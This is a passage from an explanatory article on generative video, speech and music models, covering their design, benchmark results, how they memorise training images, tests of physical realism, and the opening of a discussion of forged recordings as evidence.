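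If those figures are right, each daily user cost OpenAI more than $2 a day, or over $60 a month. But they are second-hand estimates, and OpenAI may have had other reasons. Sora had also fallen behind. In June, Artificial Analysis still listed Sora 2 for video with sound, but its rating of 1,080 points implied it would win only about 32% of votes against either of the two leading models. Sora 2 Pro cost five times as much per minute and was rated slightly lower.

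Other companies reached a different conclusion about consumer video. ByteDance added Seedance 2.0 to its video-editing app, CapCut, which reportedly has 736 million monthly mobile users. Only paying CapCut users can use the model there, which presumably helps cover its computing costs.

### Telling generated video from real footage

None of these rankings measures whether people can tell generated clips from real ones, because voters compare two generated clips. Meta's question about resemblance to real video comes closer, but its raters also compared two generated clips. Movie Gen's score of +62 against Luma means raters found its clips more lifelike far more often, but both sets could still have been easy to recognise as generated. The reports from Mediasat and The Decoder on Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, MiniMax H3 and FLUX 3 Video give no detection results either. The evidence that the newest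 models are realistic therefore consists of preference votes and the developers' samples.

The accuracy figures for generated portraits don't carry over to video, because a clip gives viewers more chances to notice a mistake. If a viewer had a 5% chance of spotting a fault in any one second, they would catch 19% of four-second clips, 54% of 15-second clips and 79% of 30-second clips of the same quality. A detection test therefore has to match real and generated clips for length. It also has to match their resolution and compression, or participants may learn to recognise the file format instead of the faults. Even a careful test with 30-second clips could underestimate how convincing a four-second forgery would be.

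## Speech, music, and sound generated with video

Most of the leading video models of 2026 also generate a soundtrack, using methods that researchers first developed for speech and music. A second of sound contains far fewer numbers than a second of video, but patterns in sound vary much more in length. Speech recordings usually have at least 16,000 samples a second. At that rate, one vibration of a deep voice lasts about 130 samples, a syllable about 3,000 and a sentence perhaps 80,000. In a song recorded at 44,100 samples a second, a chorus that returns after a minute is 2.6 million samples from where it first appeared. A voice buzzes or crackles if the model gets the shortest patterns wrong, and a song wanders from one tune to another if the model misses the longest ones.

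### Speech one sample at a time

In *WaveNet* (2016), van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues showed that a network can predict the audio samples directly. Their model generates sound one sample at a time, much as PixelCNN generates an image one pixel at a time. Each sample in an ordinary recording can take one of 65,536 levels, and the model would have to compute a probability for every level. They reduced the number of levels to 256 and spaced them more finely for quiet sounds, so samples below 1% of full volume get about 23% of the levels.

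The main difficulty was getting the network to use enough of the preceding audio. If each convolutional layer combines two neighbouring values, every extra layer extends the network's reach by only one sample, so ten layers cover 11 samples. WaveNet uses dilated convolutions, which skip over values. The first layer combines adjacent samples, the second combines results two samples apart, the third four apart, and so on up to 512. Ten of these layers cover 1,024 samples, or 64 milliseconds. WaveNet repeats the pattern to reach 240 to 300 milliseconds.

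WaveNet could use only the last two or three speech sounds it had produced. When the researchers gave it no text, it generated smooth babble of made-up words, with realistic intonation, breathing and room acoustics. To make it read a text, they supplied features such as which sound comes next. It still sometimes stressed the wrong words, because the intonation of a sentence stretches over several seconds. The researchers fixed this by adding a separate model that predicted the pitch in coarser time steps.

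Listeners then rated the speech from 1 to 5 for naturalness:

| Speech | US English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier neural network | 3.67 | 3.79 |
| Joined fragments of recordings | 3.86 | 3.47 |
| WaveNet | 4.21 | 4.08 |
| Human recordings | 4.55 | 4.21 |

WaveNet closed about half the gap between the best earlier system and human speech in English, and about two thirds in Mandarin. The comparison is fair because all the systems used the same recordings and, according to Google DeepMind (2016), the listeners did not know which system they were hearing. In Mandarin, the margins of error for WaveNet and the human recordings overlap. But each voice came from a professional speaker who had recorded more than 24 hours of speech.

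### Speech as a sequence of codec tokens

Neural codecs turn each short slice of sound into a few codes, which made the sequences short enough for a transformer. But when Borsos, Marinier and colleagues (2022), in *AudioLM*, trained a transformer to continue four seconds of speech using only codes from the SoundStream codec, the voice and room acoustics stayed the same while the words came close to babble.

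They therefore added a second kind of token. A network that had learned to fill in missing stretches of speech turned each 40 milliseconds into a list of features, and a clustering program sorted these lists into 1,024 groups. Each group's number is called a semantic token. Semantic tokens distinguish similar words such as "bit" and "bet" with an error rate of 6.7%, compared with 22.4% for codec codes, but they are poor for rebuilding sound, which codec codes do well.

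AudioLM generates speech in three stages:

1. A transformer predicts the semantic tokens for the whole passage, 25 for each second.
2. A second transformer predicts the first four codec codes of every frame, using the semantic tokens as a guide.
3. A third predicts the other eight codes, which add fine detail, in chunks of three seconds.

Borsos and colleagues trained AudioLM on 60,000 hours of English speech without any transcripts. Its first stage handles 30 seconds of speech as 750 tokens instead of 480,000 samples, so it can keep a sentence grammatical. AudioLM learned to continue a recording, but a user could not tell it what to say.

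Microsoft's VALL-E added that control. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023) treats reading aloud as a language-modelling task. The model receives a text and a short recording of a voice, then predicts the codec codes for that voice reading the text. The generated speech also keeps the recording's emotion and background acoustics. One network predicts each frame's coarse code in order, and another fills in the fine codes in parallel, which saves time. At 75 frames a second and eight codes per frame, the first network makes 750 predictions in sequence for ten seconds of speech, instead of the 6,000 needed to predict every code in order.

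### Why a few seconds of a voice are enough

Neither AudioLM nor VALL-E needs further training to imitate a new speaker. In almost all of the training recordings, the speaker, room and microphone stay the same throughout. To predict the next code well, a model therefore has to match the pitch, accent and tone of the speaker in the earlier codes. At generation time, the prompt supplies those earlier codes, so the model continues in the new speaker's voice.

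Even a short prompt quickly narrows the possibilities. Suppose half of all speakers have deep voices and use code A 90% of the time, while the other half use it 10% of the time. Without a prompt, the next code has a 50% chance of being A. After a prompt of three As, there is a 99.9% chance that the speaker has a deep voice, and the next code has a 90% chance of being A. Three seconds of speech gives AudioLM 1,800 codes, enough to identify far more than pitch. An unfamiliar voice is rarely a problem, because its features resemble those of various speakers in the training set.

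Borsos and colleagues tested which part of AudioLM's input determines the speaker's voice. They first gave it the semantic tokens of real sentences but no sample of the speaker's codec codes. The generated speech kept most of the words, but a recognition network picked the original speaker from among 291 only 3.2% of the time. When AudioLM instead continued a three-second recording, the network picked the right speaker 92.6% of the time. The codec codes therefore carry most of a speaker's identity, though rhythm and intonation seem to depend mainly on the semantic tokens.

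*VALL-E 2* (2024) claims to be the first system of this kind to reach "human parity". The claim comes from Microsoft's own tests, and a high naturalness rating doesn't show that listeners would mistake the speech for a real recording. More recent systems mostly add data, languages and speed. Alibaba released Qwen3-TTS with open weights in January 2026. It also works from three seconds of speech, and Alibaba reports training it on more than 5 million hours in ten languages, over 80 times AudioLM's 60,000 hours.

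### Music and lyrics

A model's short memory is more noticeable in music than in speech. Van den Oord and colleagues trained WaveNet on 60 hours of piano music and 200 hours of mixed genres. Even when the model could draw on several seconds of earlier audio, the genre, instruments and volume of its music changed from one second to the next, although the results were often pleasant.

OpenAI's Jukebox (2020) compressed music into codes at three levels of detail. The coarsest level had about 345 codes per second, and its transformer could take in 8,192 at once, or roughly 24 seconds of music. By the second chorus, the first was usually too far back to be included. OpenAI acknowledged that the songs lacked repeating choruses. The songs also had what Borsos and colleagues call "significant artifacts", and a minute of music took about nine hours to generate.

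Jukebox could sing lyrics, but training it meant matching words to music, and lyrics websites don't show when each word is sung. OpenAI first assumed the words were spread evenly over the song, then used software to match them to the vocals more accurately. Attention between the music and the lyrics let the network learn which word came next.

Google's MusicLM (2023) used AudioLM's design and was trained on 280,000 hours of music. Few recordings have useful descriptions, so Google used a pair of networks that place music and text in the same vector space, as CLIP does for pictures and text. During training the model received the vector of the music, and at generation time it received the vector of the user's description instead. The music followed descriptions well and kept its style for minutes, but the singing had no intelligible words.

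Suno and Udio brought complete songs with clear lyrics to the public in 2023 and 2024. A user types a description, with or without lyrics, and gets vocals and accompaniment together. Suno's version 4.5, released in May 2025, could make songs of up to eight minutes. Neither company has published its models' size or full design, so outsiders can't say how the models keep a song coherent. The companies have also disclosed little about their training data, though Suno told a US court in 2024 that its own included essentially all music of reasonable quality on the open internet.

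Open models show two ways to generate a whole song. YuE, released in 2025, can generate up to five minutes of music from lyrics divided into labelled sections such as verse and chorus. It writes the song section by section and keeps the earlier sections in its context, so a second chorus can draw on the first. At each moment it predicts one token for the voice and one for the accompaniment, which keeps loud instruments from obscuring the words. ACE-Step, also from 2025, uses diffusion on a compressed version of the whole song, so every part can influence every other part. Full attention in video does the same but needs much more computation because video has far more tokens. At about 11 tokens a second, a four-minute song has roughly 2,600, while eight seconds of high-definition video can have 176,400.

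### Adding sound after the video

The simplest way to give a video sound is to finish the picture first and have a second model add the audio, as Movie Gen does. This order suits sounds like a hammer blow or a footstep, because the picture shows when they should occur. The timing must still be precise. Sharma and colleagues describe a footstep that is a few frames off as wrong, and put the tolerance for lip movements at about one frame, or 42 milliseconds at 24 frames a second.

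This order fails most clearly with speech. The video model has already set when the mouth opens and closes, possibly without any particular words to fit. Suppose the lips move for 3.6 seconds, but the requested sentence takes 4 seconds to say at a natural pace. The voice falls further behind with each word and finishes 0.4 seconds, or nearly ten frames, after the mouth closes. The sound model can speed up the voice but can't slow the lips. Small errors in pace can add up in the same way over a longer clip.

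### Two denoisers that exchange information

Joint models generate picture and sound at the same time, so each can adjust to the other. *Improving Joint Audio-Video Generation with Cross-Modal Context Learning* (Ma, Lang and colleagues, 2026) describes a twin-stream transformer as the dominant design. In one example, described in detail in *MOVA*, a bridge with 2.6 billion weights connects a video network, which uses 14 billion weights at a time, to an audio network with 1.3 billion.

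The audio and video streams both start as noise. At certain layers, the audio and video tokens draw on each other through cross-attention. Early in the process, both streams are still vague enough to adjust. If a knife is starting to take shape above a chopping board, the audio for that moment can begin to form a thud. If the thud forms slightly later, the blow in the video can move later to match.

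The team started from an existing video model and trained the audio network separately before joining them. Joint training then had three phases, all on 1,024 processors:

| Phase | Hours of video with sound | Height in pixels | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied clips | 61,500 | 360 | 15 |
| Clips filtered for quality and lip-sync | 37,600 | 360 | 7 |
| Sharpest clips | 11,000 | 720 | 20 |

In the first phase, the program blanked out the text prompt half the time, so each stream had to rely more on the other. The team found that the bridge alone did not produce good lip-sync. Speech is harder to synchronize than an impact, which has one obvious moment to match, because the network has to learn which mouth shape goes with each sound and keep the two together throughout the sentence.

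The table shows results for several systems. A network called Synchformer estimates the offset in seconds, and another network produces the lip-sync confidence. The last column counts wrong characters in conversations, including lines given to the wrong speaker.

| System | Offset (lower is better) | Lip-sync confidence (higher is better) | Dialogue errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovi, joint | 0.515 | 6.4 | 43.6% |
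| LTX-2, joint | 0.451 | 6.1 | 22.0% |
| MOVA at 360 pixels | 0.475 | 6.3 | 17.7% |
| MOVA with stronger cross-stream guidance | 0.351 | 7.8 | 24.7% |
| Wan 2.1, then MMAudio | 0.260 | No intelligible speech | No intelligible speech |

The system that added sound afterwards had the smallest offset, so joint generation does not always synchronise better. Part of this advantage may come from the measure, since MMAudio uses timing features from Synchformer, the same network that estimates the offset. But a finished video is also plausibly a good guide to the timing of impacts. The main advantage of joint generation is that the characters can talk. In more than 5,000 votes collected by MOVA's own team, people preferred MOVA to the two-step system over 70% of the time, probably because the two-step system lacked speech as well as because of the timing.

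Cross-stream guidance uses the same arithmetic as prompt guidance, but it exaggerates the effect of the other stream rather than the prompt. It matched lip movements to the voice more closely, but it also led to more dialogue errors and slightly less natural speech. In a separate vote among versions of MOVA, people liked the guided clips slightly less.

A single network can also handle both streams. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *JavisDiT++*, put the video and audio tokens into one sequence with shared attention, then process each kind in its own layers. They trained a model of 2.1 billion weights on 780,000 captioned sounds and 360,000 videos, all public. It makes clips of two to five seconds. On their test, the model's offset was 0.832, against 0.849 for MMAudio and 1.039 for their earlier twin-stream model. The lead over MMAudio is tiny. They also used Synchformer, which measures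 the offset, to choose the examples for preference tuning, so the model was partly trained to do well on this score. The test differs from MOVA's, so the two models' offsets can't be compared.

When a model connects its video and audio streams, the two may not influence each other equally. In *All modalities are equal, but video is more equal*, Rahamim, Samuel and colleagues (2026) found that the video shaped the sound much more than the sound shaped the video. They trained the weaker direction to link the same sounds and picture areas as the stronger one. LTX-2's offset fell from 0.804 to 0.752, but the improvement for JavisDiT++, from 1.078 to 1.046, was within the margin of error. Ma and colleagues found that background parts of the picture in Ovi drew heavily on the last audio token, whatever it contained. Their own model limits each frame to sound from about the same moment.

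MOVA still handles singing, complex music and overlapping speech poorly. It may also generate thunder at the same moment as lightning, because nothing in its training specifically requires it to delay distant sounds.

### Whether listeners can tell

In controlled experiments, listeners distinguish real voices from generated ones with accuracy close to guessing, though the exact figure depends on the kind of voice. Borsos and colleagues played ten listeners 100 ten-second clips. Half were real, and the rest switched after three seconds from a real voice to speech generated by AudioLM. The listeners were right 51.2% of the time. The researchers had also compressed the real clips so that listeners couldn't identify the generated speech by the sound of the codec. The test therefore measures the model's speech more than the quality of the complete system. A classifier trained on AudioLM's output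 did much better than the listeners, detecting it with very high accuracy, but this is only weak evidence of how well it would detect speech from other systems.

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), participants who heard a real voice and its clone judged them to be the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was generated, they recognised the generated ones about 60% of the time. A clone can therefore be a good likeness even when a careful listener notices something artificial about it.

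Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) compared voice clones with generic synthetic voices in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*. Participants judged 58% of the clones, 41% of the generic voices and 62% of the real recordings to be human. These figures imply 52% accuracy at telling clones from an equal number of real voices, and about 60% for generic voices. Much of the difficulty came from doubting real voices, since participants judged 38% of them to be synthetic.

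*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo et al., 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which listeners heard two songs, one made by a human and one that an ordinary user had generated with Suno, and had to pick the generated one. They did little better than guessing when the songs were paired at random, but were right about two thirds of the time when the songs were similar. Comparing similar songs apparently made oddities in the singing and sound quality easier to hear, and someone who hears a single song on a streaming service can't make that comparison.

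Company surveys have produced more dramatic figures. In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer announced that 97% of people could not tell generated music from human music, based on an Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in eight countries. Participants heard two generated songs and one real one. If they had to label all three correctly to pass, 87.5% would fail by guessing, and even people who judged each song correctly 60% of the time would fail 78% of the time. A 97% failure rate is worse than guessing, which suggests that at least one song misled most people. With only three songs, the result depends heavily on which ones Deezer chose. Deezer also has an interest in the subject because it develops software to detect generated music.

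## What the models have learned: copying, recombination and physics

If a diffusion network always made the best possible guess of the clean image for its training set, it could only reproduce that set. The best guess is an average of the training images, in which each image has a weight proportional to

exp(−‖x_t − √a × image‖² / (2(1 − a)))

As the noise falls, small differences in distance affect the weights more. If one image's squared distance is 2 less than another's, its weight is 7.4 times the other's at a = 0.5 and about 22,000 times the other's at a = 0.9. The guess moves the sample towards the closest image, which raises that image's weight further. In the two-value example, every start ended at −1 or +1, and with a million training photographs, every start would end at one of those photographs.

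Kamb and Ganguli (2024) conclude in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* that a network can produce original images only if it fails to reach the optimum it is trained for. Generators do make new images, so they must miss that optimum in some useful way.

### Copies of training images

Image models copy a few of their training images. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) generated 500 pictures from each of 350,000 captions in Stable Diffusion's training set. Different starting noise normally gives different pictures, so near-identical ones suggest that the model memorised a training image. The team looked for captions where at least ten of the 500 pictures were nearly identical and compared those pictures with the training images. They found 94 copies by a strict pixel measure, and 109 when they included others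 they recognised by eye.

That is about one copy for every 3,200 captions, even though the captions came from the most heavily duplicated images. Most of the copied images appeared at least 100 times among the 160 million training images. The search covered only duplicated images, so it can't measure how much duplication raises the risk. But when the team tried the 10,000 most unusual images, Stable Diffusion reproduced none of them.

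Google's Imagen copied more, reproducing 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images and 3 of the 500 most unusual ones, each of which appeared only once in its training set. A model can therefore copy an image even if its training set contains no duplicates of it. Nasr and colleagues attribute the difference to Imagen's larger network and its longer training on a smaller collection.

They also trained 16 small models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and generated about a million images. These included copies of 1,280 training images, or 2.5% of the collection. Removing near-duplicates before training lowered that number by only 23%, to 986. GANs copied less than diffusion models of similar quality. In a million images each, a GAN with an FID of 2.9 reproduced 150 training images, and a diffusion model with the same FID reproduced 301. One plausible reason is that a GAN's generator never receives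 a training image.

Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found copies of training images in the output of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney v4. Some were "template verbatims", in which the model reproduces most of a training image and changes the rest. Simple comparisons miss these copies, which still turn up in systems whose developers removed duplicate training images.

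A search like this can prove that a model copies some pictures, but not that the others are original. A blend of ten photographs would pass as new, and so would a recognisable portrait of Barack Obama that matches no single photograph. The search also doesn't measure how often ordinary users get a copy. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that the earlier methods relied on extra help, such as known captions or access to the training set.

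### Two networks that drew the same face

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, tested originality more directly. They split a collection of small face photographs into two sets with no images in common, trained a network on each, and started both networks from the same noise. They repeated this with sets of different sizes:

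| Photographs in each set | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Each network copied a face from its own set |
| 1,000 | Faces resembled a training photograph but had distorted areas |
| 100,000 | The two networks drew nearly the same new face |

With 100,000 photographs, the face no longer resembled any image in either set. Neither network can have copied it, since the two sets had no photographs in common. The networks must have learned something that both sets share, such as how faces vary.

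This is strong evidence against the idea that diffusion models only copy. But it doesn't show that the networks learned the true distribution of faces, because two similar networks could make the same mistakes. The face images were also small and similar to one another. Networks trained on a mix of faces, streets and diagrams would presumably need far more than 100,000 images to agree as closely.

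Kadkhodaie and colleagues traced the agreement to the way the networks remove noise. In effect, a network describes the picture as a sum of wave-like patterns that follow its outlines and fill its smooth areas, then shrinks the patterns that don't stand out from the noise. The ideal multiplier for a pattern of strength s under noise of standard deviation σ is

s² / (s² + σ²)

With σ = 1, a pattern of strength 3 keeps 90% of its strength and one of strength 0.3 keeps 8%. The networks partly used these wave-like patterns even on artificial images where other patterns would have worked better, so the tendency comes from the networks' design as well as from the photographs.

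That explanation may not apply to current systems. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) found further support for it in convolutional networks, but the transformers in most new generators did not appear to use the same patterns.

### A patchwork of local pieces

Kamb and Ganguli explain how a network can miss the optimum and still make sensible pictures. A convolutional network uses small neighbourhoods and applies the same weights at every position, so it adjusts each pixel with little information about the rest of the picture or the pixel's position. They worked out the best possible denoiser under these two restrictions. For each pixel, it compares the surrounding patch with patches from every position in every training image, then averages the central pixels of those patches, giving the closest matches the most weight.

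Different parts of a picture can then come from patches of different training images. Each pixel in the finished picture equals the centre pixel of the training patch that best matches its surroundings.

Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. An unrestricted denoiser could produce only those two. If the neighbourhood is 3 × 3 pixels, the only rule is that each pixel must match the majority colour of the 3 × 3 block centred on it. Vertical stripes two pixels wide satisfy this rule, because at least six of the nine pixels in every block match the centre. A 32-pixel-wide image has room for 16 such stripes, each black or white, so these stripes alone can form 65,536 different pictures.

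The theory predicts individual outputs. Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to their formula and to trained convolutional networks, then measured r², the share of the variation in pixel values that the formula predicted. On each of four collections of small images, the best-matching network had a median r² between 0.94 and 0.96. The only part of the formula they fitted to the networks was the neighbourhood size at each noise level.

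The formula also reproduced a familiar kind of mistake. Like networks trained on pictures of clothing, it sometimes drew trousers with three legs. Late in sampling, the neighbourhood is less than about five pixels wide, so areas further apart than that turn into legs or sleeves with no information about how many the picture already has.

The theory fits much less well for networks with attention, which connects distant parts of the picture. On CIFAR-10, the median r² fell to 0.77 for such a network. A formula that could only copy training images reached 0.48 on the same pictures, so some of the match is easy to achieve. In many cases, the network with attention seemed to turn the formula's patchwork into a coherent object. The experiment therefore explains novelty in small convolutional models but only partly explains it in systems like Stable Diffusion, and it does not address text prompts.

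The two networks that drew nearly the same face could each have pieced it together from patches of their own training images, even though they learned from different sets. A set of 100,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels contains about 102 million patches, counting one around each pixel. Two sets of that size presumably both contain a close match for almost any piece of a face.

### The interval before copying begins

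The patchwork theory gives one reason that networks don't copy, and training time is another. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale faces and tracked image quality and copying. They counted a generated face as a copy if its distance from the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance from the second nearest.

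Quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the set. Copying began after about 300 steps for each image in the set:

| Training images | Good quality from about | Copying from about |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100,000 steps | 60,000 steps |
| 1,000 | 100,000 steps | 300,000 steps |
| 10,000 | 100,000 steps | 3,000,000 steps |

These rows apply the two measured rates to round numbers. With fewer than about 330 training images, the model starts copying them before it can make good pictures. With 10,000, there is a window of nearly three million training steps in which training can stop at any point and the model will produce good, new faces.

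Bonnaire and colleagues explain the delay in copying by the order in which networks learn. The optimal denoiser for a finite training set combines a smooth part, which is nearly the same for any large sample of faces, with sharp detail around each training image. Networks learn smooth functions first, and the sharp detail takes longer to learn as the set grows. Copying still began later for larger sets when every training step used the whole set, so the delay isn't explained by each image coming up less often.

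The networks had between 1 and 16 million weights, and larger ones reached both stages sooner. Bonnaire and colleagues also used a simpler training method than most developers do. In their tests on artificial data, networks trained with the usual method went through the same two stages but reached them in far fewer steps. The figure of 300 steps per image therefore can't predict when a commercial model starts to copy. The pattern does fit the extraction results, since Imagen trained for longer on a smaller collection and copied more than Stable Diffusion.

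### Motion in a simulated world

Recombining familiar pieces may be enough to make a convincing still picture, but a video of two colliding balls also has to follow the laws of motion. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines a physical world model as an engine that simulates real events according to those laws, and presents video generation as a direct way to build one.

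In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether a video model can learn physical laws by watching. They wrote a simulator in which simple two-dimensional shapes move and collide, which gave them unlimited video and the correct continuation of every clip. They then trained diffusion models to continue a clip from its opening frames. The models predicted new clips perfectly when conditions stayed within the training range. They improved on new combinations of familiar elements as the researchers scaled them up, but they failed when conditions fell outside the training range.

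Kang and colleagues found that the models imitated the closest training example instead of applying a general rule. Suppose a model trained on balls moving at 1 to 4 pixels per frame is tested on a ball moving at 6. The ball should travel 60 pixels in ten frames if it follows the law of inertia. A model that imitates its fastest example would slow the ball to 4 pixels per frame, so it would travel only 40 pixels.

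The models chose the closest example mainly by colour, then by size, speed and finally shape. A model trained on red balls and blue squares might therefore turn a blue ball into a square. The researchers conclude that scaling alone is not enough for video models to uncover physical laws.

Because the training data was controlled, this is good evidence about how the models failed. It is weaker evidence about commercial generators, which train on far more varied video. If a model has trained on balls moving at almost every speed, few everyday requests fall outside that range, and imitation may look the same as knowing the physical law.

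*ACWM-Phys* (May 2026) tested models that predict the video that follows from a given action, and found a similar but less uniform pattern. The models did well within the training range and worse outside it, but how much worse depended on the task. Their videos still tracked a pushed cube accurately in unfamiliar positions. When the task was pouring water and the starting level was outside the training range, the video looked plausible but the final level was wrong.

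Extra training may extend the range. *PhysRVG* (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's clips and training favours the better ones. Its software finds collisions by looking for sudden jumps in acceleration. The paper reports that a model trained only on simple pendulums could handle other pendulums, and that it learned scenes with several collisions. It illustrates these results with example clips, which don't show how often the model succeeds.

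### Filmed experiments

Physics-IQ, introduced in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, is a test made from real footage that commercial models can take. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) filmed 66 small experiments twice from each of three angles, making 396 videos. In one experiment, a rubber duck interrupts a line of falling dominoes. A model receives up to three seconds of a video's opening, or only the opening's last frame, and generates the next five seconds.

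Software compares the result with the real continuation. It measures whether movement occurs in the right places, at the right times and in the right amount, and how much the pixels differ. For location, it divides the area where both clips show movement by the area where either does. If each clip has movement in 100 pixels and 50 of those pixels are the same, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. Two real takes of the same experiment don't match exactly, so the researchers set the level of agreement between real takes at 100 points.

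Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that accepts video, was also given pairs of clips, one real and one generated, and had to pick the generated one. Accuracy closer to 50%, the rate expected from guessing, means more realistic video.

| Model | Physics score | Generated clip identified |
|---|---|---|
| VideoPoet, given several frames | 29.5 | 77.3% |
| Lumiere, given several frames | 23.0 | 86.9% |
| Runway Gen-3 | 22.8 | 74.8% |
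| Sora | 10.0 | 55.6% |

Sora's clips looked the most realistic but had the lowest physics score of all the models. Across the eight versions tested, realism and physics scores were not significantly correlated, though with so few models only a correlation above about 0.7 would have counted as significant. In one failure by Runway's model, each frame looked realistic but the sequence was impossible. As a burning match approached a glass of water, a candle appeared and the match lit it. VideoPoet, however, correctly continued a clip of paint smearing across glass.

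Sora's score reflects its camera cuts as well as its grasp of physics. It often cut to another view, although the prompt asked for a fixed camera, and a cut counts as movement in the wrong place. Motamed and colleagues expect that a version without cuts would score much better.

*WorldModelBench* (2025) avoids this problem by giving a clip one point for each of five rules it obeys. For example, objects should not pass through one another or float. A clip can still get full marks if a ball bounces a little differently from the filmed one, but also if the ball lands in entirely the wrong place.

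*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, June 2026) audited the filmed test. The team, which included two of the original researchers, revised 57.6% of the samples and improved more than a third of the prompts. The old and new rankings of six models had a Kendall correlation of 0.46, where 1 means the same order, which corresponds to about four of the 15 pairs of models changing places. The original scores are therefore a poor guide to which model is best, but the gap between 29.5 and 100 is too large to depend on the exact order.

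*World Models* (2026), a survey from the same month, concludes that current generators reproduce patterns consistent with physical laws, such as objects falling, but don't enforce those laws.

### Faults that developers acknowledge

Developers' own statements are useful evidence here because companies have little reason to exaggerate their products' faults. The Decoder's *Runway's Gen-4.5 edges past Google and OpenAI in text-to-video benchmark* (2025) lists three that Runway described when it released the model:

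- Effects can come before their causes, as when a door opens before anyone pushes the handle.
- Objects can disappear after something briefly hides them.
- Actions succeed too often, so a badly aimed shot still goes in.

Attempts in generated videos may succeed too often because of the training data, since people are more likely to post a video of a shot that goes in. A model that has learned this data well would then reproduce the bias. Gen-4.5 led a ranking based on blind votes at the time, which suggests that voters either missed these faults or cared more about other qualities. Google made a similar admission about Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash a year later, Mediasat reported. These statements show that the problems persist in leading models, but they don't include failure rates.

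### Visual tasks without special training

Other results suggest that video models learn more than surface appearance. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Veo 3 on tasks it had not been specifically trained for. The model could outline objects, detect edges, simulate the use of tools and solve some symmetry puzzles. It also solved some mazes by generating a video that showed the route. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, expect video models to do for vision what language models did for text, where models that learned many tasks from predicting text replaced a separate program for each one.

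*Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) describes a later study in which video models outlined anatomical structures in CT scans and predicted later phases of a scan. Outlining an organ requires information about where it ends, so generating video must have taught the models something about separate objects.

But a model that can solve a task may not do so reliably, and a correct video doesn't reveal how the model reached the answer. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple may fall in a clip only because the prompt asked for it. If a language model expands the prompt first, as in some image systems, it may also supply part of the solution.

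Familiar scenes are also weak evidence that a model has learned a general rule. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) describes Veo 3's video of a basketball bouncing downstairs as respecting gravity and conserving momentum. But bouncing balls are common in online video, and Kang and colleagues' models did well on familiar motion too. A video of a ball bouncing under the Moon's gravity would be a better test.

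### The dispute over predicting pixels

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, argues that generating pixels is a wasteful way to learn how the world works. Most of the detail in a video is unpredictable or irrelevant. If a ball rolls past a tree in the wind, for example, you can predict the ball's path without predicting how every leaf will move, which is impossible anyway.

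Suppose the leaves cover 5,000 pixels, each of which varies unpredictably by about 30 levels. Even the best single prediction has a squared error of 5,000 × 30² = 4.5 million. Putting the ball in the wrong place might make 200 pixels wrong by 100 levels, which adds only 200 × 100² = 2 million. Training a network on pixels therefore strongly pushes it to use its capacity on whatever small part of the leaves' movement it can predict.

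LeCun's alternative is to predict a summary of the video. *A Survey* (2025), which covers world models for robots, describes his V-JEPA design, in which a network learns abstract representations by predicting the missing parts of a video. These representations can omit details such as the leaves while keeping the ball. Training has to stop the network from taking the shortcut of giving every video the same representation. Latent diffusion prevents this shortcut by freezing its autoencoder.

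Researchers who work on generative world models have several replies. Motamed and colleagues note that language models learn grammar by predicting text, although their loss has no explicit term for grammar. They concede that good prediction doesn't guarantee understanding, but argue that better understanding should improve prediction, so training should favor it. Diffusion also weakens part of LeCun's objection, because it samples one possible future instead of averaging them all. Most video generators already work on latents that omit barely visible detail, though these still have to include the leaves.

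Another objection to both approaches is that watching videos shows a model what tends to happen together but doesn't let it change one thing and observe the effect. Open umbrellas and rain appear together in ordinary footage, for example, but a passive viewer can't open an umbrella on a dry day to check whether that causes rain. Children can run this kind of experiment with their toys. V-JEPA also trains on recorded video, so moving from pixels to summaries doesn't remove the limitation. *World Models* leaves open whether passive video is enough or a model needs to act on its surroundings.

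The physics tests above cannot settle the argument with LeCun, because they compare generators only with real footage or other generators. A network may draw a ball's path badly even if it represents the path correctly, and it may draw a familiar path well without representing any physical law. It would be fairer to train a pixel model and a representation model on the same videos with the same computing power, then test whether each can identify which of two continuations is physically possible.

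## Alarm about forgery, and how far events have borne it out

A forged clip can convince viewers even if the model that made it hasn't learned any physics. AI researchers were warning about forged video by 2017, when the best generators could draw a celebrity's face but not produce a believable clip.

### Why recordings count as evidence

A recording supports a claim because the recording is much more likely to exist if the claim is true. Bayes' rule, written with odds, shows how much support it gives:

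odds after = odds before × P(recording | it happened) / P(recording | it didn't happen)

Suppose 10% of bribery accusations against politicians are true, and a real video surfaces in 20% of the true cases. Out of 10,000 accusations, 200 would come with a real video. If faking a video takes a film studio, perhaps 0.1% of the 9,000 false accusations come with a fake, which makes 9 fakes. An accusation with a video is then 96% likely to be true. If anyone can make a convincing fake at home, and 10% of false accusations come with one, there are 900 fakes. A video then raises the probability that an accusation is true only from 10% to 18%.

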